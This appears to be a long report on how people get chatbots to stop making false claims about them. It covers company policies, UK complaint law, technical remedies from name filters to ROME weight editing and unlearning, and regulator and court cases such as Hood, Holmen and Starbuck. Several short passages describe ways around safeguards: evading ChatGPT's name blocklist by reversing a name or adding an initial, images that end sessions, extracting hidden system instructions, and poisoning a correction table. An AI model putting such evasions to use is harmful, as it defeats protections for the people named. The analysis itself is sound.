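A well-known mayor can easily show that an answer is about him, but he has to overcome the argument that the public should know about its mayor. A private person called John Smith faces little of that argument, but he may be unable to show that the answer is about him because many people share his name.

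OpenAI also told the regulators that it can now block one detail about a public figure and leave accurate information available. In a case like Brian Hood's, the company could block the false bribery accusation and still let people read about his career. This makes it much easier to balance privacy against public access when the detail is false. The balance is still difficult when the detail is true but old, or when nobody can establish whether it is true.

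### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, words its offer of correction somewhat more firmly than OpenAI does. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises a "reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in outputs, but warns that the complexity of its models may make this impossible. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same clause in the policy in May 2026. The table uses this version, which Anthropic replaced on 8 July 2026.

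| | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How to ask | Privacy portal or email | Email |
| Proof of identity | Government-issued ID or other proof required | Company may ask for enough information to confirm identity |
| Evidence | Chat links, detailed reasons and supporting documents | Correction clause lists none |
| Promise | To consider the request under the law and the models' technical capabilities | To make a reasonable effort, which may not succeed |
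| After a refusal | Complaint to a regulator | Appeal to the company by email, or complaint to a regulator |

Anthropic's appeal process could matter a good deal in practice, because someone the company turned down for lack of proof can come back with a better document. OpenAI's instructions are more useful to someone preparing a request, because they list the evidence the company wants. Both companies' terms allow them to do nothing if a correction proves too difficult. But these terms do not determine what the law requires, and a regulator may expect more than a company has promised.

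### The British duty to handle complaints

Since 19 June 2026, section 103 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has required organisations in Britain that control personal data to run a complaints procedure. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* set the starting date, and the duties to acknowledge and answer complaints apply only to those received on or after that day. *How to deal with data protection complaints* (2026), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, allows no exemptions from the need for a procedure.

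Someone who makes a correction request asks a company to change some data, while someone who complains under the Act alleges that the company has broken data protection law in connection with their data. The dentist could therefore complain about the false answer or about the way the company handled her request.

The company has to make complaining easy, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. It must also make appropriate enquiries, keep the complainant informed and tell her the outcome, all "without undue delay". The ICO's *What do we do when we receive a complaint?* (2026) explains that the 30 days start on the day after the complaint arrives, so a company that receives one on 1 December has until the end of 31 December to acknowledge it. The duty to investigate begins on receipt, so the company may not put off the investigation until then.

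The Act sets no fixed deadline for the outcome. This gives a company time to test a model properly, but the dentist is guaranteed a date only for the acknowledgement, which can be an automatic email. Whether a delay is undue depends on the case, and the factors the ICO mentions include the complexity of the issue and any harm the complainant is suffering. A company should therefore deal with a false claim that drives patients away every week faster than with a wrong middle name.

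The ICO also expects less proof of identity than OpenAI's removal procedure does. The ICO's *How do we prepare to handle data protection complaints?* tells organisations that they may need to ask for proof if they doubt a complainant's identity, but must not ask for more once they have enough information to be satisfied. A complainant still has to show that the data relate to her, so the Act does not help people whom a company cannot tell apart from their namesakes.

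Someone who is unhappy with the outcome can complain to the ICO. According to *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the regulator will look more closely at any organisation about which it receives twelve complaints in one month, and may then search for patterns. Twelve people with modest complaints about the same model could therefore draw attention to a fault that none of them alone could have shown to be widespread.

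### Records and published outcomes

The ICO recommends that organisations record the date of a complaint, their acknowledgement, the relevant conversations and documents, the outcome and any action they took. It suggests they may also want to track recurring themes. For a model error, these records leave out most of what an engineer would need.

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| The exact false claim and the prompt that produced it | Lets the developer repeat the test |
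| The date, the model version and whether web search was on | Shows which product to examine |
| The number of test queries and how many produced the claim | Gives an error rate to compare with later tests |
| The evidence for the true facts | Lets another reviewer check the decision |
| The reason for accepting or refusing the request | Separates wrong complaints from unproven ones |
| The remedy and the results of tests after it, including on later models | Shows whether the correction worked and lasted |

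Any estimate of precision depends heavily on why requests were refused. Suppose a company receives 100 requests about its chatbot's answers. It can't verify who 40 of them are about, it fails to reproduce the claim in another 20, and it judges the remaining 40, of which 30 turn out to be correct. If it records every refusal as a mistaken complaint, precision is 30 per cent. Among the requests it judged, precision is 75 per cent. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, because nobody established the facts in the 60 requests that weren't judged.

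Such records contain personal data, and the ICO reminds organisations not to keep it longer than they need it. A company can follow this and still keep a model's error rate and the reason for a decision after deleting the passport scan. OpenAI already keeps an audit record of deletion requests so it can verify that it has complied with them.

Companies could publish totals from these records without naming anyone. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives worldwide figures for 2024. The company completed almost 99 per cent of correction requests in whole or in part, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. These figures probably describe mostly changes to users' own account details rather than requests from people like the dentist, but OpenAI does not separate the two. The only reason it gives for refusing requests is that it may be unable to verify an account,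 which an affected third party may not have, and three days is very little time to weigh evidence about a disputed claim.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* could eventually produce more data in Britain, because it allows the government to make organisations report how many complaints they receive. The ICO's *General feedback* confirms that they do not have to do so yet. The power covers only the number of complaints, so a company could comply without revealing how many were correct or whether it changed anything in response.

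## Changing what the model says about one person

Once a company accepts that a claim about someone is false, it has to decide what to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the legal remedies require a record that can be corrected, but a language model keeps no separate record for each person. A European taskforce on ChatGPT nevertheless stated in May 2024 that the duty of accuracy covers a chatbot's output and that technical difficulty does not excuse a company from it.

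Brian Hood's case is useful for comparing remedies because the false claim and the true one are both short. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT listed him among the guilty parties in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, an arm of Australia's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers say he reported the bribes, and he was never charged. A perfect remedy would make ChatGPT call him the whistleblower and change nothing else. Some remedies act only on questions and answers, while others change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

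### Blocking a name

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) recounts that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to keep the false statements about Hood out of ChatGPT's answers after he threatened to sue. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT was cutting off its replies whenever his name came up. A filter outside the model checked the conversation against a short list of names and ended the reply with an error message if it found a match.

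Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor whose name was on the same list, asked OpenAI about the filter for an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reprinted. The company told him that it was a patch from early 2023 and covered a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person.

A name block needs no training, and it works for any question that brings up the exact name. 404 Media found that ChatGPT failed even when a user wrote "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. But Zittrain could get past the block on his own name by adding his middle initial. A filter that looks only for "Brian Hood" would also let through an answer that accused him without naming him, for example if a user asked about a mayor who had once worked at Note Printing Australia. The block also did not apply to OpenAI's API, which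 other companies use to build products on its models, so their chatbots could still call Hood a criminal.

The filter removed true information along with the false. Users could no longer learn from ChatGPT that Hood had exposed the bribery. When Zittrain asked who founded the Berkman Klein Center, the answer listed two of his colleagues but not him. He had never complained about ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had apparently spot-checked a few professors' names in 2023 and added his to the filter list because of something the checker saw.

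Jonathan Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment, was blocked too. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) objects that a person can vanish from a system because of the system's own mistake and have little recourse. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group hostile to ChatGPT, still got no answer about him in April 2025, two years after he first wrote about the accusation.

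A name block hides the fault, which is its worst feature for oversight. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but Hood can no longer ask ChatGPT about himself to find out whether the model would still accuse him.

### The David Mayer case

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". Hundreds or thousands of people probably share the name, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which of them, if any, it was blocked for. OpenAI lifted the block in early December and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The blocks on Hood, Turley, Zittrain and two other men stayed in place.

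The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, and for years the professor had trouble travelling, moving money and receiving academic letters. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to ChatGPT's error. Either way, the professor had already suffered from the same weakness, because a list of names doesn't distinguish between people who share a name.

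Blocking a name does the most damage when the name is common and the error is rare. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions a month about people named David Mayer. Of these, 100 concern the man who complained, and 2 per cent of the answers to those contain the false claim. Blocking the name prevents two false answers and 9,998 other answers. It also affects users who are not asking about any David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes the name.

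Outsiders could also exploit the block. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with the name in barely legible letters would end a ChatGPT session, and the user might not know why. A website could in principle keep ChatGPT from reading its pages by putting a blocked name in the text.

Entrepreneur reports that after the fix, ChatGPT replied that "David Mayer" could refer to several people and asked for more context. For a common name, asking for context is a far better safeguard than not answering.

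### Blocking a single fact

OpenAI's newer option of blocking a single detail needs a more capable filter than a name block does. Software can find the name "Brian Hood" by matching letters, but the false claim can be worded in many ways: he "was convicted", "served time over the banknote affair" or "was one of the executives who paid the bribes". The company therefore needs a second model, or something like it, to judge whether each answer makes the claim. Some accusations will get through if the filter is too loose, while one that is too strict will also block true sentences such as "Hood was never convicted" and news reports about ChatGPT's mistake. Binns and Edwards expect even sophisticated filters to make both kinds of error.

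The filter also removes a wrong answer without supplying the right one. If a user asks what Hood did at Note Printing Australia, the model may produce a new falsehood that nobody has blocked, for example that a court acquitted him.

Fact-level blocking is still much better than blocking his name, since the rest of the information about him stays available. It could help private people with common names even more, because a filter could look for the name together with the false claim and not affect others who share the name. But OpenAI described this option only for public figures.

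### Searching the web first

ChatGPT can search the web before answering a question about someone who has requested a correction. The system adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This would probably help Hood, because reliable reports describe him as the whistleblower and the answer can link to them. A search takes extra time and computing power, but the company can start using it without retraining the model.

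The accuracy of the answer then depends on the pages the search finds. A search for Binns's views on robot actors could turn up the article with his invented quotation, and the chatbot could repeat the quotation with a link that makes it look well sourced. Many pages about Hood now discuss what ChatGPT said about him, so a careless summary of one could repeat the accusation as fact. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada welcomed the links because users can check them, but noted that OpenAI had not explained how GPT-4 chose its sources.

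When the source is bad, Binns can at least ask the website to take the quotation down. Asking a search engine to remove the link may help less than it used to, because a model can paraphrase a page without linking to it, as *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues.

Search does not change the model's weights, so the false claim can return whenever search is off. The Canadian regulators describe search as a separate, optional tool that starts when the model's output calls for it or when the user clicks an icon. If someone asks who was convicted over Note Printing Australia without mentioning Hood, a rule that depends on his name will not apply, and the model may supply his name from its training. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people, the company's models answered between 15.5 and 70 per cent of questions correctly without search, and averaged 41 per cent. Those figures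 exclude GPT-5, which did much better on later tests.

### Adding an instruction

A system instruction is text that a developer puts in front of every conversation. OpenAI could add the sentence "Brian Hood reported the bribery at Note Printing Australia and was never charged." This states what is true as well as ruling out what is false, and it can work however the user words the question, since the model processes the sentence along with the question.

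This approach becomes impractical as the number of people grows. At 25 words each, corrections for 10,000 people would add 250,000 words to every request, even one for a recipe. The company could add a correction only when the relevant name appears, but then it would again miss questions about the scandal that do not mention Hood. Zittrain notes that users sometimes extract these hidden instructions. Anyone who did so would see the names of the people and the accusations they wanted removed.

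Binns and Edwards do not expect instructions to work every time. A model usually follows them, but a long conversation or an unusual request can weaken their effect.

### Fine-tuning and editing the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. For Hood, these might be fifty differently worded questions about the bribery case, each with an answer that calls him the whistleblower. OpenAI says it may try fine-tuning when it accepts a correction. It is hard to teach the model one fact without disturbing others. Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports that plain fine-tuning taught GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the new fact every time, but the model then gave wrong answers to nearly 90 per cent of questions about neighbouring subjects. In Hood's case, a similar failure could lead the model to call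 everyone at Note Printing Australia a whistleblower, including the people who paid the bribes.

Meng and colleagues proposed a more precise method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which in this case are "Brian Hood", "role in the bribery case" and "culprit". The aim is to replace "culprit" with "whistleblower" while keeping the subject and relation the same.

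They first looked for where the model retrieves a fact. In causal tracing, the researcher scrambles the numbers that represent the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores its internal states a few at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, which in Hood's case would be the end of "Hood".

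Each layer contains a step that multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a table of weights, W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of model, explains that one can think of this step as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. ROME changes the memory as follows.

1. It records the key k\* that reaches W when the model processes the last token of "Brian Hood".
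2. It searches for a value v\* that would make the model complete the sentence with "whistleblower".
3. It changes W so that k\* returns v\*.

The new table is

W′ = W + u aᵀ

where a is a list of numbers derived from k\*, and u = (v\* − Wk\*) / (aᵀk\*). Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. The change is the product of one column and one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

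The same formula gives the side effects. For any other key k, the value changes by u(aᵀk). If aᵀk is zero, the value stays the same. If it is a tenth of aᵀk\*, the other subject's value shifts by a tenth of the correction. ROME uses statistics from a large sample of text to choose the vector a so that these overlaps are usually small, but they are rarely zero, and the shifts can add up over a thousand edits.

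Editing therefore still has the problem of namesakes. The key comes mainly from the name, so another Brian Hood has much the same key unless earlier words distinguish the two. An edit about the bribery case can also disturb other answers about Hood himself. Because the edit acts where his name appears, it may not change the answer to a question that asks who the culprits were without naming him.

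*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether causal tracing identifies the right layer to edit. This weakens the explanation behind ROME more than the method itself, since an edit can work for reasons other than the ones its inventors proposed.

### Edits under realistic use

Published tests of editing used to report success rates of about 96 per cent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that these tests were far too easy. The testers fed the model the correct answer token by token as it generated its own, then cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The old test would score only "April 1st" and mark the answer correct. In Hood's case, the same test would pass a model that called him a "whistleblower, who later went to prison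 for bribery", because it would score only the first word.

Yang and colleagues took questions that three open models had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the models, and let them reply in full. When they made one edit at a time to a fresh copy of Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods succeeded in 38.5 per cent of cases on average. ROME succeeded in 58.5 per cent, falling to 41.1 per cent when the question was reworded. A constrained form of fine-tuning succeeded in 61.1 per cent, falling to 56.0 per cent with rewording.

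A company that receives complaints every day has to edit the same model repeatedly. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME's success rate was 0.1 per cent on all three models. The constrained fine-tuning averaged 40.5 per cent, and the other methods averaged about 3 per cent. The edits also damaged unrelated knowledge, and the edited models averaged 21.3 per cent on a test of how well they had kept it. One method, GRACE, kept unrelated knowledge intact by storing its edits in a separate module, but it corrected only about 2 per cent of the errors.

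Making the edits in batches does not solve this. Meng's team designed MEMIT, a successor to ROME, to edit many facts together. It did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no method reached 30 per cent at any batch size larger than one edit. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20, later batches quickly undid the first. Hood's correction could therefore be lost when the company later corrected what the model says about someone else.

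A thousand edits is few compared with the number of requests a large company can receive. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google processed 3,231,694 requests to remove search results in the five years to May 2019, or nearly 1,800 a day. A chatbot company that had to make edits at that rate would reach 1,000 in about 14 hours. Many of Google's requests concerned true information, so the comparison exaggerates the need for edits, but not by enough to make these methods practical.

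Other tests suggest that the editing method matters a good deal. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical facts into open models. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, did well on single edits, but its success rate was close to zero after 50 to 100. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, still had moderate accuracy after 100. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on stories that put each new fact in context, and on questions that take several steps of reasoning. It added the facts in five successive batches, with only a modest loss of the earlier ones. For Hood, such a story might explain how he discovered the bribes and whom he told, so that the model could also answer questions about why he testified. These results are encouraging, but the models were small and open, so the success rates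 may not carry over to ChatGPT.

Another approach is to keep the corrections outside the model's weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes INLAY, which has a table of corrected answers and a gate that checks whether a question matches one of them. Deleting a row removes the correction and leaves no trace in the model. But if the gate matches a question to the wrong row, the user gets a confident wrong answer with no warning. An attacker who can write to the table can also insert falsehoods as easily as the company inserts corrections.

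Outsiders may be able to check whether a company has edited a model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one structure of a ROME update can reveal which layer the update changed. An auditor would need access to the weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not publish for their main models.

### Unlearning

Editing replaces one answer with another. Machine unlearning tries to make the model behave as if certain text had never been in its training data. In a simple version, the developer trains the model to minimise

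L_keep − λ L_forget

where each L measures how badly the model predicts a set of text, and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. Training makes the model worse at predicting the text to forget and tries to keep it good at everything else.

Unlearning is poorly suited to Hood's problem. The false claim may have come from accurate reports of the case, and unlearning those reports would also remove the evidence that he was the whistleblower. The model would then have even less information about him and could guess again unless it also learned to decline to answer. Unlearning makes more sense for Mario Costeja González, who wanted an old but accurate notice forgotten, or for someone falsely accused on a particular web page.

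Unlearning also harms a model's general performance. Binns and Edwards cite a 2024 benchmark by Shi and colleagues in which the methods that forgot best caused heavy losses early on, though forgetting about four times as much text did little further harm. Such benchmarks test whether a model has forgotten texts, and the results are hard to translate into numbers of people because one article may mention a dozen people, while a well-known mayor may appear in thousands of articles. Binns and Edwards therefore think unlearning might work best for people like Binns, who appear on the web often enough for a model to have learned about them but not so often that forgetting them becomes unmanageable.

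OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that removing information from a trained model is not currently feasible, because each training step builds on all the earlier ones and there is no record of which text changed which weight. It therefore blocks the information in ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training runs. Retraining without the text is the surest way to remove its influence, but it is far too expensive to do for each request. After OpenAI put a filter on the name of Alexander Hanff, whom ChatGPT had declared dead, he asked the company to delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It does not seem to have done so at his request, though it has since retired both models.

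### Which remedies last

| Remedy | Speed | Reach across rewordings | Side effects | Next model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | Fast | Any wording that contains the exact name | Removes true answers and answers about namesakes | Lasts as long as the filter runs |
| Blocking one fact | Fast once the filter exists | Depends on how well the filter matches meanings | Can block denials and reports of the error | Filter carries over but needs new tests |
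| Web search first | Fast | Questions that identify the person | Slower answers, and errors from web pages | Lasts as long as the rule runs and search is on |
| System instruction | Fast | Wide but unreliable | Longer inputs, and names may leak | Text carries over, but the new model may follow it differently |
| Fine-tuning | Slower, because it needs training and tests | Good if the examples vary | Can spread the new answer to other people | Company must repeat it |
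| Weight editing | Fast for one fact, slower with proper tests | Partial | Damage grows with the number of edits | Company must recompute it |
| Unlearning | Slow | Uncertain | Loses true facts and some general ability | Lasts only if the text stays out of new training data |

For someone like Hood, the best choice today is a web search backed by a fact-level filter. The search supplies the true account, and the filter can catch the accusation when search is off. A name block is defensible for a few days while the company prepares something better, but it is a bad permanent solution. In practice, the name block from early 2023 was still running almost unchanged at the end of 2024.

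Changes to the weights do not carry over when a company trains a new model from scratch, and the new training data may contain the same misleading text as the old. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined officially corrected mistakes in EU laws and internet standards, as well as scientific papers that journals had retracted. Publishers list these corrections in a structured form that a developer could download, but if the training data holds the text as first published, the correction is missing unless whoever collected the data added it. No public list records that Brian Hood was the whistleblower, so a developer has to keep its own list of corrections and put the same questions to every new model before release. It takes roughly 3,000 queries to be fairly sure of catching a claim that appears in 0.1 per cent of answers. A company can run these automatically,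 while Hood would have to type them himself.

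## Complaints to regulators, courts and the public

Brian Hood's lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI, and within weeks it promised to filter out the false claim about him. Other people whose complaints a company refuses or ignores can also turn to regulators, courts or the public. A data protection regulator can make the company hand over records and, in many countries, order it to change its practices. A court can forbid a statement and award damages. Publicity has no legal force, but a company may react to it within days, while regulators and courts usually take months or years.

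### Complaints to European regulators

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it on certain prompts.

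The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement in May 2024. In June OpenAI answered Schrems's access request, but noyb thought the answer was incomplete. In September the authority concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 it was with a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending 19 months after it was filed.

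The group's second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely called a child murderer. The story said he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison, and it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when someone asked who a person was, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. That change applied to everyone and came before his complaint, so the complaint can't have caused it. noyb objects that the false information may still be in the model. Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending about ten months after filing.

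Both cases went to Ireland because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. A company whose data processing affects people in several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI's has been in Ireland since 15 February 2024. One regulator can therefore deal with a fault for the whole EU, but complaints from every member state go into the same queue.

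In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used to train its models. They were dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch regulator that October. The complaint reached the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, in April 2024. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), it first wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024, nearly a year after the original complaint, and OpenAI answered the complainant three weeks later with a copy of the data it held.

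The complainant was still unhappy. OpenAI then searched its training data for their email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs. The regulator asked the complainant to get in touch if the outcome was unsatisfactory, heard nothing, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. It closed the file on 9 May 2025, 692 days after the original request, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The regulator's letter produced in three weeks what the complainant had wanted for over a year. But the result applied only to this complainant, and anyone else with the same problem would have to start again.

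### Italy's ban and its fine

Italy's regulator got faster results by halting ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it suspended the ban subject to conditions. One was that people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, must be able to have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April with a way to request erasure, and told the regulator that correction was not yet possible. It also added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI changed the product and its procedures but not the underlying model.

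In November 2024 the regulator imposed a penalty that did not last, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The grounds included an unreported data breach, the lack of a legal basis for training and the absence of age checks, but not false statements about individuals.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Italy's regulator had opened the sanctions case in January 2024, three weeks before Ireland became the lead authority, and argued that it could still punish violations completed before that change. The judge held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because a change of lead authority applies to any case in which a regulator has not yet adopted its final decision. She did not rule on OpenAI's other nine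 grounds of appeal. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

The Cross-Border Data Forum found that, as of March 2026, no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. For people trying to correct false claims about themselves, the emergency ban did more in a month than the fine did in the 16 months before the court annulled it. But a ban affects every user, so a regulator is unlikely to impose one over a single false biography.

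### The Canadian investigation

The Canadian inquiry into ChatGPT also began with one person, who complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their information without consent. The federal privacy commissioner took up the complaint in April 2023. A month later the office closed it and opened a broader investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. That investigation examined the whole system, but the complainant in effect gave up an individual ruling.

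The regulators had access to evidence that complainants can't get. They interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, obtained the results of the company's internal evaluations, and tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never assessed how accurate they generally were about people. Many people could have reported false biographies without finding this out.

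The four regulators upheld the complaints in May 2026 but did not agree on whether OpenAI had put matters right.

| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Conditionally resolved, because new measures greatly reduce the remaining risk |
| British Columbia | Unresolved, because training on scraped data breaks the province's consent rules |
| Alberta | Unresolved, for the same reason under its own law |
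| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability, unresolved on consent, and no finding on accuracy |

The differences come from the four laws rather than the facts. Under those laws, the provincial regulators can issue orders, while the federal one can only make recommendations. OpenAI has to send quarterly progress reports to all four regulators until it has met its commitments. One commitment, due within six months, is to test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives.

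The process took 37 months, which is slow for someone who needs a correction now. By the end, OpenAI had retired the models that the regulators tested, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that the company applied its new safeguards only to later models. The result is still better for oversight than one more blocked name, because the process changed how OpenAI builds its models and which records outsiders can see.

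### Defamation suits in the United States

Hood never took his case to court, but people in the United States have sued. Their cases depend largely on what the company knew.

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, and the summary included a made-up accusation that Walters had embezzled the group's money. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued. OpenAI won in May 2025, and the court did not order any change to the model.

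The Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a later ruling, explains why Walters lost. OpenAI had shown warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and in those circumstances a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. The first reason means that a careful reader who checks a claim helps the victim but also makes it harder for the victim to win in court.

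Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its Bing search had mixed information about him with information about a convicted terrorist. In October 2024 a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration, so there will be no public ruling on who was right.

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, had customers who acted on the error. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers explained that they had seen Google search results saying the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued in March 2025. Google tried to move the case to federal court, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had asked too late. In those ten months, the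 courts had decided only where to hear the case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, considers the claim considerably stronger because of the economic losses.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August, with Starbuck agreeing to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Claims Journal (2026) reports only that he dropped the case. The settlement did not disclose what, if anything, Meta changed in its model.

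Robby Starbuck's $15 million suit against Google is the best-documented American example of repeated complaints, although the details are his allegations, which the court has yet to test. In December 2023 he learned that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent two notices to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. He then recorded 22 false outputs between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of rape, a fictitious ex-wife and a shooting.

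PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google's spokesperson replied that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023". That reply does not fit well with the dates of the 22 outputs, if Starbuck recorded the dates correctly.

Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He must show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, not only in the company as a whole. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. She found it possible that his notices had reached the people who control the chatbot's answers and that those people had chosen to do nothing.

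It is hard to tell from the ruling whether he will win, because at this stage a Delaware judge decides only whether a claim is possible. The judge even let stand an allegation that the chatbot had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so that number is quite likely made up too.

### Notice and blocking

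Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a rule for such cases in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He starts from the view that Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text that a company's own model writes. He repeated this view in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion of Starbuck's case. Under his rule, an affected person would take the following steps.

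1. She tells the company exactly which false statement its model makes about her.
2. The company looks into it and takes reasonable steps to block that statement.
3. If it does not, and the model repeats the statement, she can argue that the company now knows it is false. This is what a public figure has to prove.

Volokh calls this notice-and-blocking. It needs no new law, and it gives a complaint legal weight even if nobody at the company has read the original answer. Walters would have been in a better position under this rule if he had written to OpenAI first and the false claim had then come up again.

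One objection is that companies will block too much. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an American appeals court raised this concern about websites, reasoning that a company that becomes liable on receiving a notice has an incentive to delete without investigating. Volokh can answer that nobody loses the right to speak when a company blocks its own AI's output, but readers still lose information. ChatGPT stopped talking about Hood altogether, and a politician could send notices about true stories as easily as false ones. A rule that counted blocking the false claim as compliance, but not blocking the person's name, would reduce this damage.

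A company can look for a source for a disputed claim, and if the news article that the model cites doesn't exist, the company knows enough to block the claim. This is true even when the company can't tell who is right, which some will say is often the case, as with the accusation against Jonathan Turley.

A more serious difficulty is that models generate new falsehoods. Starbuck's 2023 notice was about a white supremacist, while many of the outputs in his suit are about sexual assault. If knowing about one false claim does not count as knowing about the next, a company could block each in turn and never be liable, however unreliable its model is about him. If it does, one notice could make the company liable for almost anything the model later generates about him. The Delaware judge has not settled this. She kept Starbuck's early posts in the case as possible evidence of malice, partly because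 Google had merged Bard into its successor, Gemini. She also noted that nobody had shown her what the two legal notices said.

Notice-and-blocking also does not help someone who has not found the error. A private person usually has another way to sue, because American law generally requires her to prove only negligence, not actual malice. She could argue that a company was careless to release a model without any check on invented criminal records.

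### German orders and the AI Act

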